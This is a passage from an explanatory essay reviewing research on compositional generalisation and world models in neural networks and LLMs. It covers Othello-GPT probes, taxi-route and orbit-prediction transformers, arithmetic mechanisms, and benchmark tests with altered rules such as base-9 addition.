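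Dziri and colleagues suggested that the models match fragments of the graph against fragments from training instead of carrying out the whole procedure. To check this, they trained GPT-3 further on a known set of multiplications. It became nearly perfect on multiplications of the sizes in that set but failed almost completely on larger ones. The fragments of calculation behind its correct answers tended to be common in the training examples. Models also often got the last digit right but the middle digits wrong. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can learn it as a separate pattern.

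Later systems can multiply much longer numbers. In 2024 Deng, Choi and Shieber trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on worked solutions and gradually removed the written steps. The model then multiplied nine-digit numbers without written steps, with up to 99 per cent accuracy. In informal tests that Deng posted online, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did fairly well up to nine digits in 2024, and o3-mini up to about 13 digits in 2025, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, struggled beyond four. The four-digit limit therefore came from how developers had trained and used the earlier models, not from the transformer itself. Accuracy still fell as the numbers grew longer, as expected from a weak capacity. But outsiders don't know how many long multiplications o1 and o3-mini were trained on, so these models may still be matching subgraphs, with a larger stock to draw on.

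### More data or more varied data

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) give the clearest support for scale, using small networks. They trained standard networks on families of tasks built from a shared set of parts, and found that increasing the data and the network size led to success on new combinations. They also prove that a plain network can represent such a family with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of parts. Going from 20 parts to 40, for example, raises the number of possible three-part combinations from 1,140 to 9,880 but only doubles the number of units needed.

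Redhardt and colleagues first titled their paper *Scale leads to compositional generalization*. The later title suits the finding better, because the finding holds only if the training examples sufficiently cover the space of tasks. More examples help if they include more of the combinations, but other experiments suggest that a larger network alone may not help. *COGITAO* (2025) tested networks of 1 million, 5 million and 25 million weights on visual puzzles, and performance on unseen combinations did not noticeably improve with size. Each network had 100,000 training examples, so the result does not contradict Redhardt and colleagues, who increased the data as well.

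In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image models while separately varying the amount of data, the number of different concepts and the share of possible combinations that appeared in training. Success on new combinations depended on the diversity of the training data rather than its quantity.

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned to obey three-word commands, and they handled unpractised commands much better when the vocabulary was larger. The largest vocabulary had six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, which make 180 commands. The smallest had four, four and three, which make 48. The robots succeeded on 85.1 per cent of the unpractised commands with the large vocabulary and 29 per cent with the small one, although they did equally well on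 the practised commands in both cases. They always practised a third of the commands, so the share of combinations seen in training can't explain the difference. With the large vocabulary, a robot practised each verb in about ten commands on average, compared with four for the small one, which may have helped it learn the verb as a separate part of the command.

This should encourage proponents of scale, since web text is extremely varied. But the variety needed also grows with the number of things to combine. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) examined two-step lookups, such as finding the profession of John's mother. The number of examples a network needed to handle new combinations rose as a power of the number of symbols, and changing the training settings made no significant difference. A rare word that appears in few contexts may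 therefore remain as isolated as "jump" was in SCAN, even in a vast training set.

### Chain of thought with two operations

Zhao, Tan and colleagues reach the most pessimistic conclusion of the recent studies in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained a very small transformer, with four layers and 32 numbers to represent each token, to apply two operations in a row to a four-letter string and write down the intermediate string. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The other moves the last letter to the front. Given ABCD, the model should write NOPQ and then QNOP.

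Two operations can form four ordered pairs. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model on three of the pairs and tested it on the fourth, it got 0.01 per cent of the problems right, compared with 100 per cent on a pair from its training set. When the missing pair was the same operation twice, the intermediate string was always right but the final answer was almost always wrong, because the model continued as it would have for the most similar training pair. When they trained it on a single pair and tested it with the order reversed, every final answer was right but every intermediate string was wrong. Replacing the letters and moving them give the same result in either order, so the model could apply the operations in the order it had learned and still get the correct answer.

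The model also got every string of three or five letters wrong, and tended to add or drop letters so that its working had the usual four. Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage", and still do in the version published in 2026.

The experiment shows that a model can write out intermediate steps without having learned a general procedure, and can reach a correct answer from working that doesn't support it. It is much weaker evidence that chain of thought can't become general. A model trained on three pairs of operations can learn them as three separate routines, because nothing in its training rewards it for treating the operations as interchangeable parts. The robots with 16 practice commands also did badly. Zhao and colleagues found that further training in which the unseen pair made up about 0.015 per cent of the data quickly fixed the failure, and that the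 fix was faster the closer the new pair was to the old ones. They regard this as a patch, but it may equally mean that the model could reuse most of what it had learned and lacked only a little evidence about how to combine it.

### Reinforcement learning on nested functions

Reasoning models get much of their training from reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about what it adds. Some think it only makes a model more reliable at producing answers it could already produce occasionally. The main evidence is that the model from before reinforcement learning often does as well as the trained one when both get many attempts at each problem.

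Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this view with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an LLM from Meta with 8 billion weights. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas". Another reverses the string, which would turn "tiheas" into "saehit". They first taught the model what each function does, then trained it further by various methods without showing it the definitions. Finally, they tested it on nested functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

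| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with two functions also solved about 15 per cent of problems with four. On problems with five, its lead over the original model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. If the training had only made the model more reliable at finding answers it could already produce, the lead should have shrunk with more attempts. Before the training, more than half of the model's responses to three-function problems ignored the nesting completely. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in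 applying a single function.

The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17 per cent of puzzles with three numbers. A model that had also practised nesting string functions solved 35 per cent, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that had practised nesting but did not know the basics of Countdown failed completely.

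Composition may not be the "genuinely new" skill that Yuan and colleagues claim it is, because Llama's pretraining text contains a great deal of computer code, which is full of nested functions. The model may already have known how nesting works and learned only to apply this to functions it had memorised. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then enabled the model to solve held-out problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. In their experiments, fine-tuning on correct solutions helped early on but then levelled off. Yuan and colleagues also found that it did less well than reinforcement learning.

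*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to this. A model was first trained on separate arithmetic skills, then with reinforcement learning on problems that chain three to five of them. Reinforcement learning improved the model substantially if the earlier training had included some two-part problems, but achieved nothing if it had included none, even though the model had all the separate skills. The paper describes this finding as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

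A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. Yuan and colleagues let the model try each problem 16 times and discarded those it failed every time. A model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time has about an 81 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 0.1 per cent of the time, the chance is under 2 per cent, and it has almost nothing to learn from. Llama began with two-function problems, some of which it could already solve. A model that has never combined anything and starts on three-part problems may never receive a reward.

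Several studies agree that practising skills separately is not enough for a model to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills. The models often scored more than 69 per cent on each skill, but the gains mostly failed to carry over to problems that required both. Yuan and colleagues reply that nothing in that training rewarded combination, which fits their own result for single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that transfer works better in the other direction, with training on combined tasks also improving the separate skills.

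The structure of a combination matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked a model through reinforcement learning on the arithmetic task Countdown and sorted its solutions by structure. The model learned to handle more numbers than it had in training, and structures it had not seen. But it mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before lopsided ones, and stayed unreliable on those that nest to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)). One possible reason is that the model writes from left to right, so in a right-nested expression it has to choose the first number before it has worked out the rest.

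### From small models to frontier models

The findings about practice in combining seem to hold for larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems, each with a checkable answer, into pairs in which a model needs the first answer to solve the second problem. The table compares the average accuracy of models that practised on these pairs with that of models that practised only on ordinary problems. Both were tested on chains of three problems, which neither group had practised.

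| Weights in the model | Ordinary problems only | With two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

All four models improved, and the smaller ones improved most. The 4-billion-parameter model with practice nearly matched the 14-billion-parameter model without it. But the models had already been trained on web text, so the three-part problems may have resembled something in that text.

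In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data at a much larger scale than in SCAN. They trained several models of 0.6 billion weights from scratch, each on about 1.2 trillion tokens. One received varied data throughout. For the first half of training, another received a tenth of the usual examples, repeated ten times each, and a third received text that an LLM had rewritten in more common words and standard forms. Zou and colleagues conclude that data concentrated on the patterns in a benchmark raises narrow scores but limits broader learning, and that varied data leads to better generalisation. Part of their evidence is a statistical measure of the weights that they treat as a sign of healthy learning. By the end of training, 78.6 per cent of the weight matrices in the model with varied data were in the range they consider healthy. The figure was only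 61.2 per cent when they trained a model on the same varied data but kept the size of its learning steps high. Because this training setting affects the measure so strongly, the measure is doubtful evidence about the effects of data.

A failure in a tiny network is a poor basis for predicting one in an LLM, although Zhao and colleagues assert that their principles extend to large pretrained models. An LLM was trained on far more combinations, and varied combinations helped most in these experiments. Success in a small network is more informative, because it shows that a standard design can acquire the ability without built-in symbols, given suitable training. It does not show whether a particular LLM has had such training for a particular kind of problem. Failures on longer sequences, deeper nesting and unfamiliar structures recur across SCAN, COGS and Countdown, so testing these is the most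 promising way to look for the same weakness in the largest models. Only a developer could repeat the SCAN experiment on one of these models, because it would require removing every combined use of some word from trillions of training tokens, then testing whether the trained model could use that word in the same ways as all the others.

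## What researchers find inside trained networks

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can record its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the network processes a token. If a network that plays a board game keeps track of the pieces, researchers should be able to read their positions from the activations.

Researchers do this with a probe, a small separate program that predicts one property from the activations. They run the network on many games, record the activations after each move, and train the probe to predict what stands on a given square. Then they test it on new games. A linear probe only adds up the activations with fixed weights, so it succeeds only if the activations contain the information in a simple form. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network. It can find more complicated patterns, but it may also work out the answer itself from other information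 in the activations.

To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations so that the probe's reading changes, then check whether the network's output changes to match. In a coherence test, which doesn't require access to the network's internals, researchers collect its outputs in many situations and check whether any single world (one board, one street map, one law of gravity) is consistent with all of them.

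### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips the lines of opposing discs it encloses. One move can flip discs far across the board, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each move written as one of 60 tokens, such as "E3". The training data included no description of the board or of how discs flip.

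On new games, the network's preferred next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a version without any games that started with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

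Linear probes misread at least 20 per cent of squares, while nonlinear probes misread only 1.7 per cent at the best layer. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes misread about 26 per cent, which suggests that their low error depended partly on what the trained network had learned. To intervene, Li and colleagues gradually adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed from, say, a white disc on E6 to a black one. The network then tended to predict moves that were legal on the altered board.

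In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell explains that she was not impressed at first because the activations might have contained only a compressed list of the moves, from which a powerful enough probe could have computed the board. She changed her mind after Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes worked when the labels were changed to "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. These probes classified squares correctly 99.5 per cent of the time.

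The labels matter because Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so the activations that stand for it reverse every turn, and a linear probe trained to detect "black" finds a signal that cancels out. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, reports that simple changes along the directions found by linear probes can edit the model's representation of the board almost perfectly. Mitchell and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the claims of Nanda and colleagues. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, with very similar features.

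### A model made of local rules

The probes show that Othello-GPT computes the board, but they don't show how. A group of student researchers looked at individual units for their 2024 interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. One rule they found is, roughly, that if somebody has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The rule is often right, and when it is wrong, other rules outweigh it in later layers. The students also found units that respond to particular arrangements of discs that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and units in three of the network's layers recognised about three quarters of them almost perfectly. The students' best guess was that the network combines many independent rules instead of using a compact procedure, although they could not rule out that it does both.

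Readers of the report replied that a transformer may have to work this way. The obvious procedure is to start with the opening position and update it after each move, which can take up to 60 steps. Othello-GPT has eight layers and produces no intermediate text, so it has to do many checks at once. An algorithm can also look like many small checks when a machine runs it in parallel. On this view, the important question is whether a short description could generate all the rules. A network with a separate, unrelated rule for each part of the board would have learned much less than one whose rules all followed the same pattern.

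Mitchell writes that if the students' conjecture is right, the network is more like Ptolemy's system of epicycles than a modern orrery. It would be mostly accurate, but hard to use for new questions and hard to adapt to, say, a 10×10 board. She accepts that the representation captures something causal and relevant to the task, since interventions on it change the network's moves, but she considers it unproven that the representation is abstract and easy to use. She concludes that there is not yet strong evidence for emergent abstract world models in LLMs.

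Research on another board game, chess, gives some evidence that networks contain more than local rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents the best moves of future turns, and that in certain positions its choice of move depends on these representations. This is closer to what the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943, that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head to try out alternatives. But Leela receives the current position as its input, so the study doesn't bear on Marcus's complaint that LLMs lose track of the pieces.

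### Directions without a map

A network that has learned a world only in patches may give answers that each look reasonable but contradict one another. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for such contradictions in transformers trained on routes through a Manhattan street network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, but no map. One transformer learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

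All three networks scored very well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe could recover the current intersection from their activations in at least 91 per cent of examples. The first network found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time for pairs of places absent from its training data.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of the game Connect Four to show why making legal moves is weak evidence that a network tracks the board. Players drop discs into seven columns, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. The difference between two positions may not affect which moves are legal until many moves later, so a good test has to check more than the next move.

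Vafa and colleagues' compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and share a destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so a network with a consistent map should accept the same ones. Their distinction test compares routes to different places and checks whether the network identifies continuations that are possible after only one of them. They also introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it rated lowest, always leaving some way to reach the destination.

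| Network trained on | Compression score (maximum 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Detour probability 1% per turn | Detour probability 10% per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 66% | 6% |
| Shortest routes with altered lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 64% | 4% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

In the 1 per cent condition, each turn had a 1 per cent chance of a detour. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes this as blocking 1 per cent of the streets, which makes the result sound milder than it is. The shortest routes in the training data averaged a little under 40 turns, so about 32 per cent of routes would include a detour. The success rate fell by 33 percentage points, so a single detour was apparently enough to make the network fail almost every time.

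Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that best fitted the directions from the random-walk network. Some of its streets had impossible orientations, and others would need flyovers. To check whether a few errors in the directions could have caused this, they added errors at the same rate to directions from the real map. The map reconstructed from those directions was much closer to the real one.

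The random-walk network, however, handled detours nearly perfectly even though its map was incoherent by this measure. When random detours replaced half of its turns, 97 per cent of its routes were still valid. It had many more training examples than the others (91 million, compared with 31 million and 2.9 million), but the network with 31 million did no better than the one with 2.9 million, so the kind of example probably mattered more than the number. Efficient routes contain no examples of a car recovering from a wrong turn. Random training data helped in Othello too, where a network trained on championship games failed the coherence tests and broke down after detours, while one trained on random games passed. Varied training data also helped small networks to combine familiar parts in new ways.

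The low scores of the shortest-route networks should also be read cautiously because these networks were trained to predict the efficient turn. They should give a low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, whether or not they have a good map. The failure after detours is harder to explain this way, since the network then has to find some legal route to its goal.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on LLMs, using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about what could come next, and it scored 0.21 for compression. The highest compression score among the eight models was 0.53, from a version of Qwen 1.5. All eight predate reasoning models, so these scores may be a poor guide to how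 LLMs perform when they check the clues in a chain of thought.

### Kepler's orbits and Newton's force

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths from the fact that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on two masses and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits takes the same step. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

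They then tested what the network had learned by giving it a new task with little data, on the principle that a learner's guesses about unfamiliar cases reveal its assumptions. They trained it further to predict the force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger version with thousands of solar systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, and one of them, $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, doesn't include distance. These formulas show that the predictions were too far from Newton's law for the search to find it, though the network probably doesn't contain the formulas themselves. The search found the correct law every time when it used predictions from a very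 simple program, which was given the true masses, positions and velocities and copied from the two most similar known cases.

The path of a light planet reveals almost nothing about its mass, so the network might have had no way to learn the force. To address this, Vafa and colleagues supplied two true force values for every test system in the larger test, after which only the distance varied within a system. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The resulting formulas were still wrong.

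Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network's input was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of distant ones, and it never fully learned the intervals' order. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the token representations, a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. The network therefore couldn't measure distance accurately enough to compute a force that depends on it.

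They gave a new network plain numbers instead of tokens, and added noise during training so that it would learn to recover from small errors. What it learned then depended on how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force only roughly. With two positions it was the other way round. The reason is visible in the equation for the next position after a short time step $\Delta t$:

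$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The rest is the acceleration $a$, the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions has to compute this acceleration, whereas one given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them instead.

Liu and colleagues treat the Newtonian network as the one with real understanding, and speculate that it would cope better with unfamiliar situations. They did not test this, and the ellipse-fitting network predicted orbits more accurately. They also probed their new networks without intervening on them, so it's unclear how the networks use what the probes found. Still, the study shows that the 2025 failure was not a limit of transformers as such. It also shows that networks that predicted well did not represent the force until the researchers restricted their view in a way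 that suited Newton's law. This restriction builds in a small amount of structure, much less than Marcus recommends but more than Sutton would like.

Vafa and colleagues also gave orbits to three LLMs from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions and the force at ten of them, without stating that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the remaining positions were poor. LLMs can readily state Newton's law, so this resembles ChatGPT's failure to apply a chess rule it had just explained. The test was small, though, with only five solar systems.

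In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also trained an Othello-playing network to output the whole board. It often got some discs wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The study's explanation is that training on the next move rewards a network only for the parts of the board that affect that move. Learning to predict moves still helped with another task. A transformer trained this way first could tell which colour had more discs 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that learned the task from scratch.

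### How language models add and look things up

Othello-GPT and the orbit networks each learned a single task, and an LLM might organise its knowledge differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four LLMs, including two versions of Llama 3, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching, replacing one component's activations with those from an unrelated sum, such as 21 + 17, and measuring how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. This identified a set of components that accounts for 96 per cent of the smaller Llama's performance on arithmetic prompts. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough.

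Most of these units follow simple rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Others respond to patterns in the numbers to be added or subtracted. No single rule gives the answer, but a few together can. If one group of units boosts numbers from 150 to 180, another boosts those ending in 8, and a third boosts those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 is boosted by all three. Nikankin and colleagues found that 91 per cent of the most important units follow rules of this kind. They conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor carry out a proper algorithm.

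Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, found something similar in 2025 when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these give 95, provided the estimate is off by less than 5. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. That explanation evidently described how people add, so a model's account of its own reasoning is poor evidence about the mechanism.

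The rule about last digits is exact and covers every pair of numbers, so this method is more than interpolation between stored sums. But it is less general than carrying digits, because longer numbers require an ever more precise estimate. This is consistent with GPT-4's multiplication getting worse as the numbers grew. Both studies looked at answers that the model gives without writing out its working. A model that does write it out can use the school method and needs the shortcuts only for single steps.

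The Anthropic researchers also traced how the model answered a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" They found internal features for Texas that became active between the mention of Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced these features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. So the model combines two facts internally, as a transformer with several layers can in theory do to find the profession of John's mother. The model also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Because either route could produce the correct answer, only the intervention showed that the two-step route was in use. But the method relies on an approximate copy of the network, and the researchers said it gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

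### How complete a world model has to be

Some networks clearly contain partial world models that they use. Othello-GPT's internal board meets the hardest requirement, because changing it changes the moves the network predicts. The evidence for LLMs is thinner and mostly concerns single facts and short calculations. These studies do not justify Quanta Magazine's conclusion that today's generative AI systems learn bags of heuristics "instead of world models". A collection of local rules can add up to a representation of the board, as in Othello-GPT, and a network can have a useful model in one area and none in another. Little of this evidence concerns causes in Pearl's sense, because the rules of Othello and the streets of Manhattan only determine which moves are possible. The orbit studies come closer, because a force explains why a planet moves as it does, but their results depended on how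 researchers set up the training.

None of these networks meets Marcus's definition, which requires a persistent record that the system can update. The interventions partly answer his complaint that nobody can point to where a network stores something, since researchers can find and change the representation of square E6 or the state of Texas. But Othello-GPT works out the position from the list of moves each turn, and its layers are arranged so that it can't start from the board it worked out the turn before. An LLM that writes down the position after every move would get round this, because the text is then a persistent record that the model can correct. Testing whether it does so reliably doesn't require looking inside the network.

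Mitchell thinks that people also rely on a mixture of abstract models and rules of thumb. She guesses that limits on memory, speed and energy force people to form abstractions, while an LLM has room for an enormous number of specific rules. If people rely on rules of thumb too, it is unreasonable to demand a complete and consistent model from a machine. Many people know several routes through their town but could not draw its map. Most of them can still get round a closed street, though, which the taxi network trained on shortest routes could not do. The gaps in people's own models therefore don't excuse a network that fails after one small change to a task it otherwise does almost perfectly.

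## What happens when familiar tests are altered

Researchers outside an AI developer cannot remove a word from an LLM's training text, as the SCAN experiment required, but they can change the test. They take a task that a model does well and either change something that should make no difference, such as the names in a word problem, or change one rule while keeping the reasoning the same. Accuracy should fall if the model relies on resemblance to training cases, but not if it uses a general procedure.

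Addition in base 9 shows what changing a rule means. Base 9 has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is 10, which stands for nine. To add 47 and 35 in base 9, start with 7 + 5, which makes twelve, or one nine and three units. Write 3 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 83. In base 10 the same digits give 82. A person who understands carrying has to adjust only the point at which to carry, whereas a model that has learned base-10 sums as such will tend to answer 82. (Only sums with a carry in base 9 are useful here, since 12 + 34 is 46 in both bases.)

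### Base 9, turned compasses and rearranged chess pieces

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered 11 tasks in this way and gave both versions to GPT-4 and three other models of the time. A model could fail because it had overlooked the new rule, so they added an easier comprehension check for each task. For base 9, the model had to name the number that follows a given one. The table shows some of GPT-4's results when it was prompted to think step by step.

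| Task | Change | Usual version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a Python program returns | Positions in a list count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Place objects from compass directions | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
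| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | One attribute follows a different rule | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 passed nearly all the checks that it understood the instructions, so misunderstanding them explains little of its fall in accuracy. The fall varied too much between tasks to support one verdict on the model. GPT-4 kept most of its accuracy in logic. But it showed almost no ability to judge chess openings from the new starting position, where its score was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

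Models seem to do better when the altered condition is common in training text. GPT-4 scored 60.2 per cent in base 8 and 74.0 per cent in base 16, which programmers use, and did worse in base 9, although 9 is closer to 10. Google's PaLM-2 improved from 84 to 95 per cent when north and south were swapped, possibly because the vertical axis runs downwards in some plotting software.

With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6 to 79.7 per cent, and with 16 it reached 88.4 per cent, though Wu and colleagues stress that a gap to base 10 remained. Four examples cannot contain the answers to a thousand new sums, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. This is what one would expect if the capacity were weak rather than absent.

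When adding four-digit numbers with no examples, GPT-4 still got 83.4 per cent right in base 10 but only 14.6 per cent in base 9. Wu and colleagues attribute such differences to memorisation, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 can hardly have stored most of the answers. It more likely uses a procedure that works only in base 10. Researchers have found such procedures inside other models, in the form of rules about last digits. For example, in base 10, numbers ending in 7 and 5 have a sum ending in 2, but in base 9 the sum ends in 3.

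Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some altered tasks may simply be harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, and a musician who transposes a melody often recalls it in the usual key first, which adds a step. They did not test people, but expected that people would adapt if they had enough time. This is plausible, but it leaves open how large a drop in performance is normal. In general, the models that did best on the usual versions also did best on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues therefore conclude that a model can recite and reason at once, to varying degrees.

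### Changed numbers, idle remarks and different symbols

Changing the names and numbers in a problem is a less demanding test than changing the rules. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular school mathematics benchmark, into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in the blanks to make many versions of each. Accuracy varied from version to version, and most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Some of the drop may be because the new numbers made the arithmetic harder.

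Their most striking result came from adding an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across models, such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent, and the accuracy of OpenAI's first reasoning models also fell. Nearly every number in a school problem is there to be used, so a model that has learned this pattern will tend to use the five as well. A child might make the same mistake, but would probably correct it if told that some details are irrelevant.

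Rewording is another change that should not matter, but experiments with it are easy to get wrong. For *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o reword 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Six models averaged 54.5 per cent on versions that described key names and terms indirectly, compared with 61.5 per cent on the originals, but these figures deserve little weight. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, reportedly got only 29.2 per cent of the original questions right, barely better than guessing among four answers, which suggests a fault in the scoring. GPT-4o also scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals.

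Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, provide better evidence about recent models. They showed models a string of identical items and asked how many there were, without letting them run code. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. Half of their measurements on 205 models were 50 items or fewer, and the highest was 627. One leading model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the items but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did, whereas an abstract procedure for counting would work equally well for any symbol.

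Capacity depended more on the model than on the choice of symbols, however. When Dai and Fan tried 11 combinations of symbol and separator on 16 models, differences between models accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in capacity and differences between symbols for 6 per cent. The better counters mostly stayed better whatever they were counting. Among six models of similar ability, by contrast, the symbols accounted for 30 per cent. The models seem to have a real but limited ability to count, and how far they can count depends partly on the form of the items.

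Dai and Fan tested 77 models with and without chain of thought, and the median counting capacity was the same. They suggest that notes do not help because the items are identical, so a model cannot tell which item a note such as "40 so far" refers to. They also tested three models on tasks with a running value that could be written down, and these models handled much longer inputs. A model that can run code could count the items with one line of Python, so the limit applies only to models working without such tools.

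### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers have used experiments to answer each other's claims about how well language models solve letter-string analogies, the puzzles that Mitchell's program Copycat solved. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or surpassed college students on several kinds of analogy, including letter strings. They considered the ability emergent because GPT-3 had not been trained specifically on these problems.

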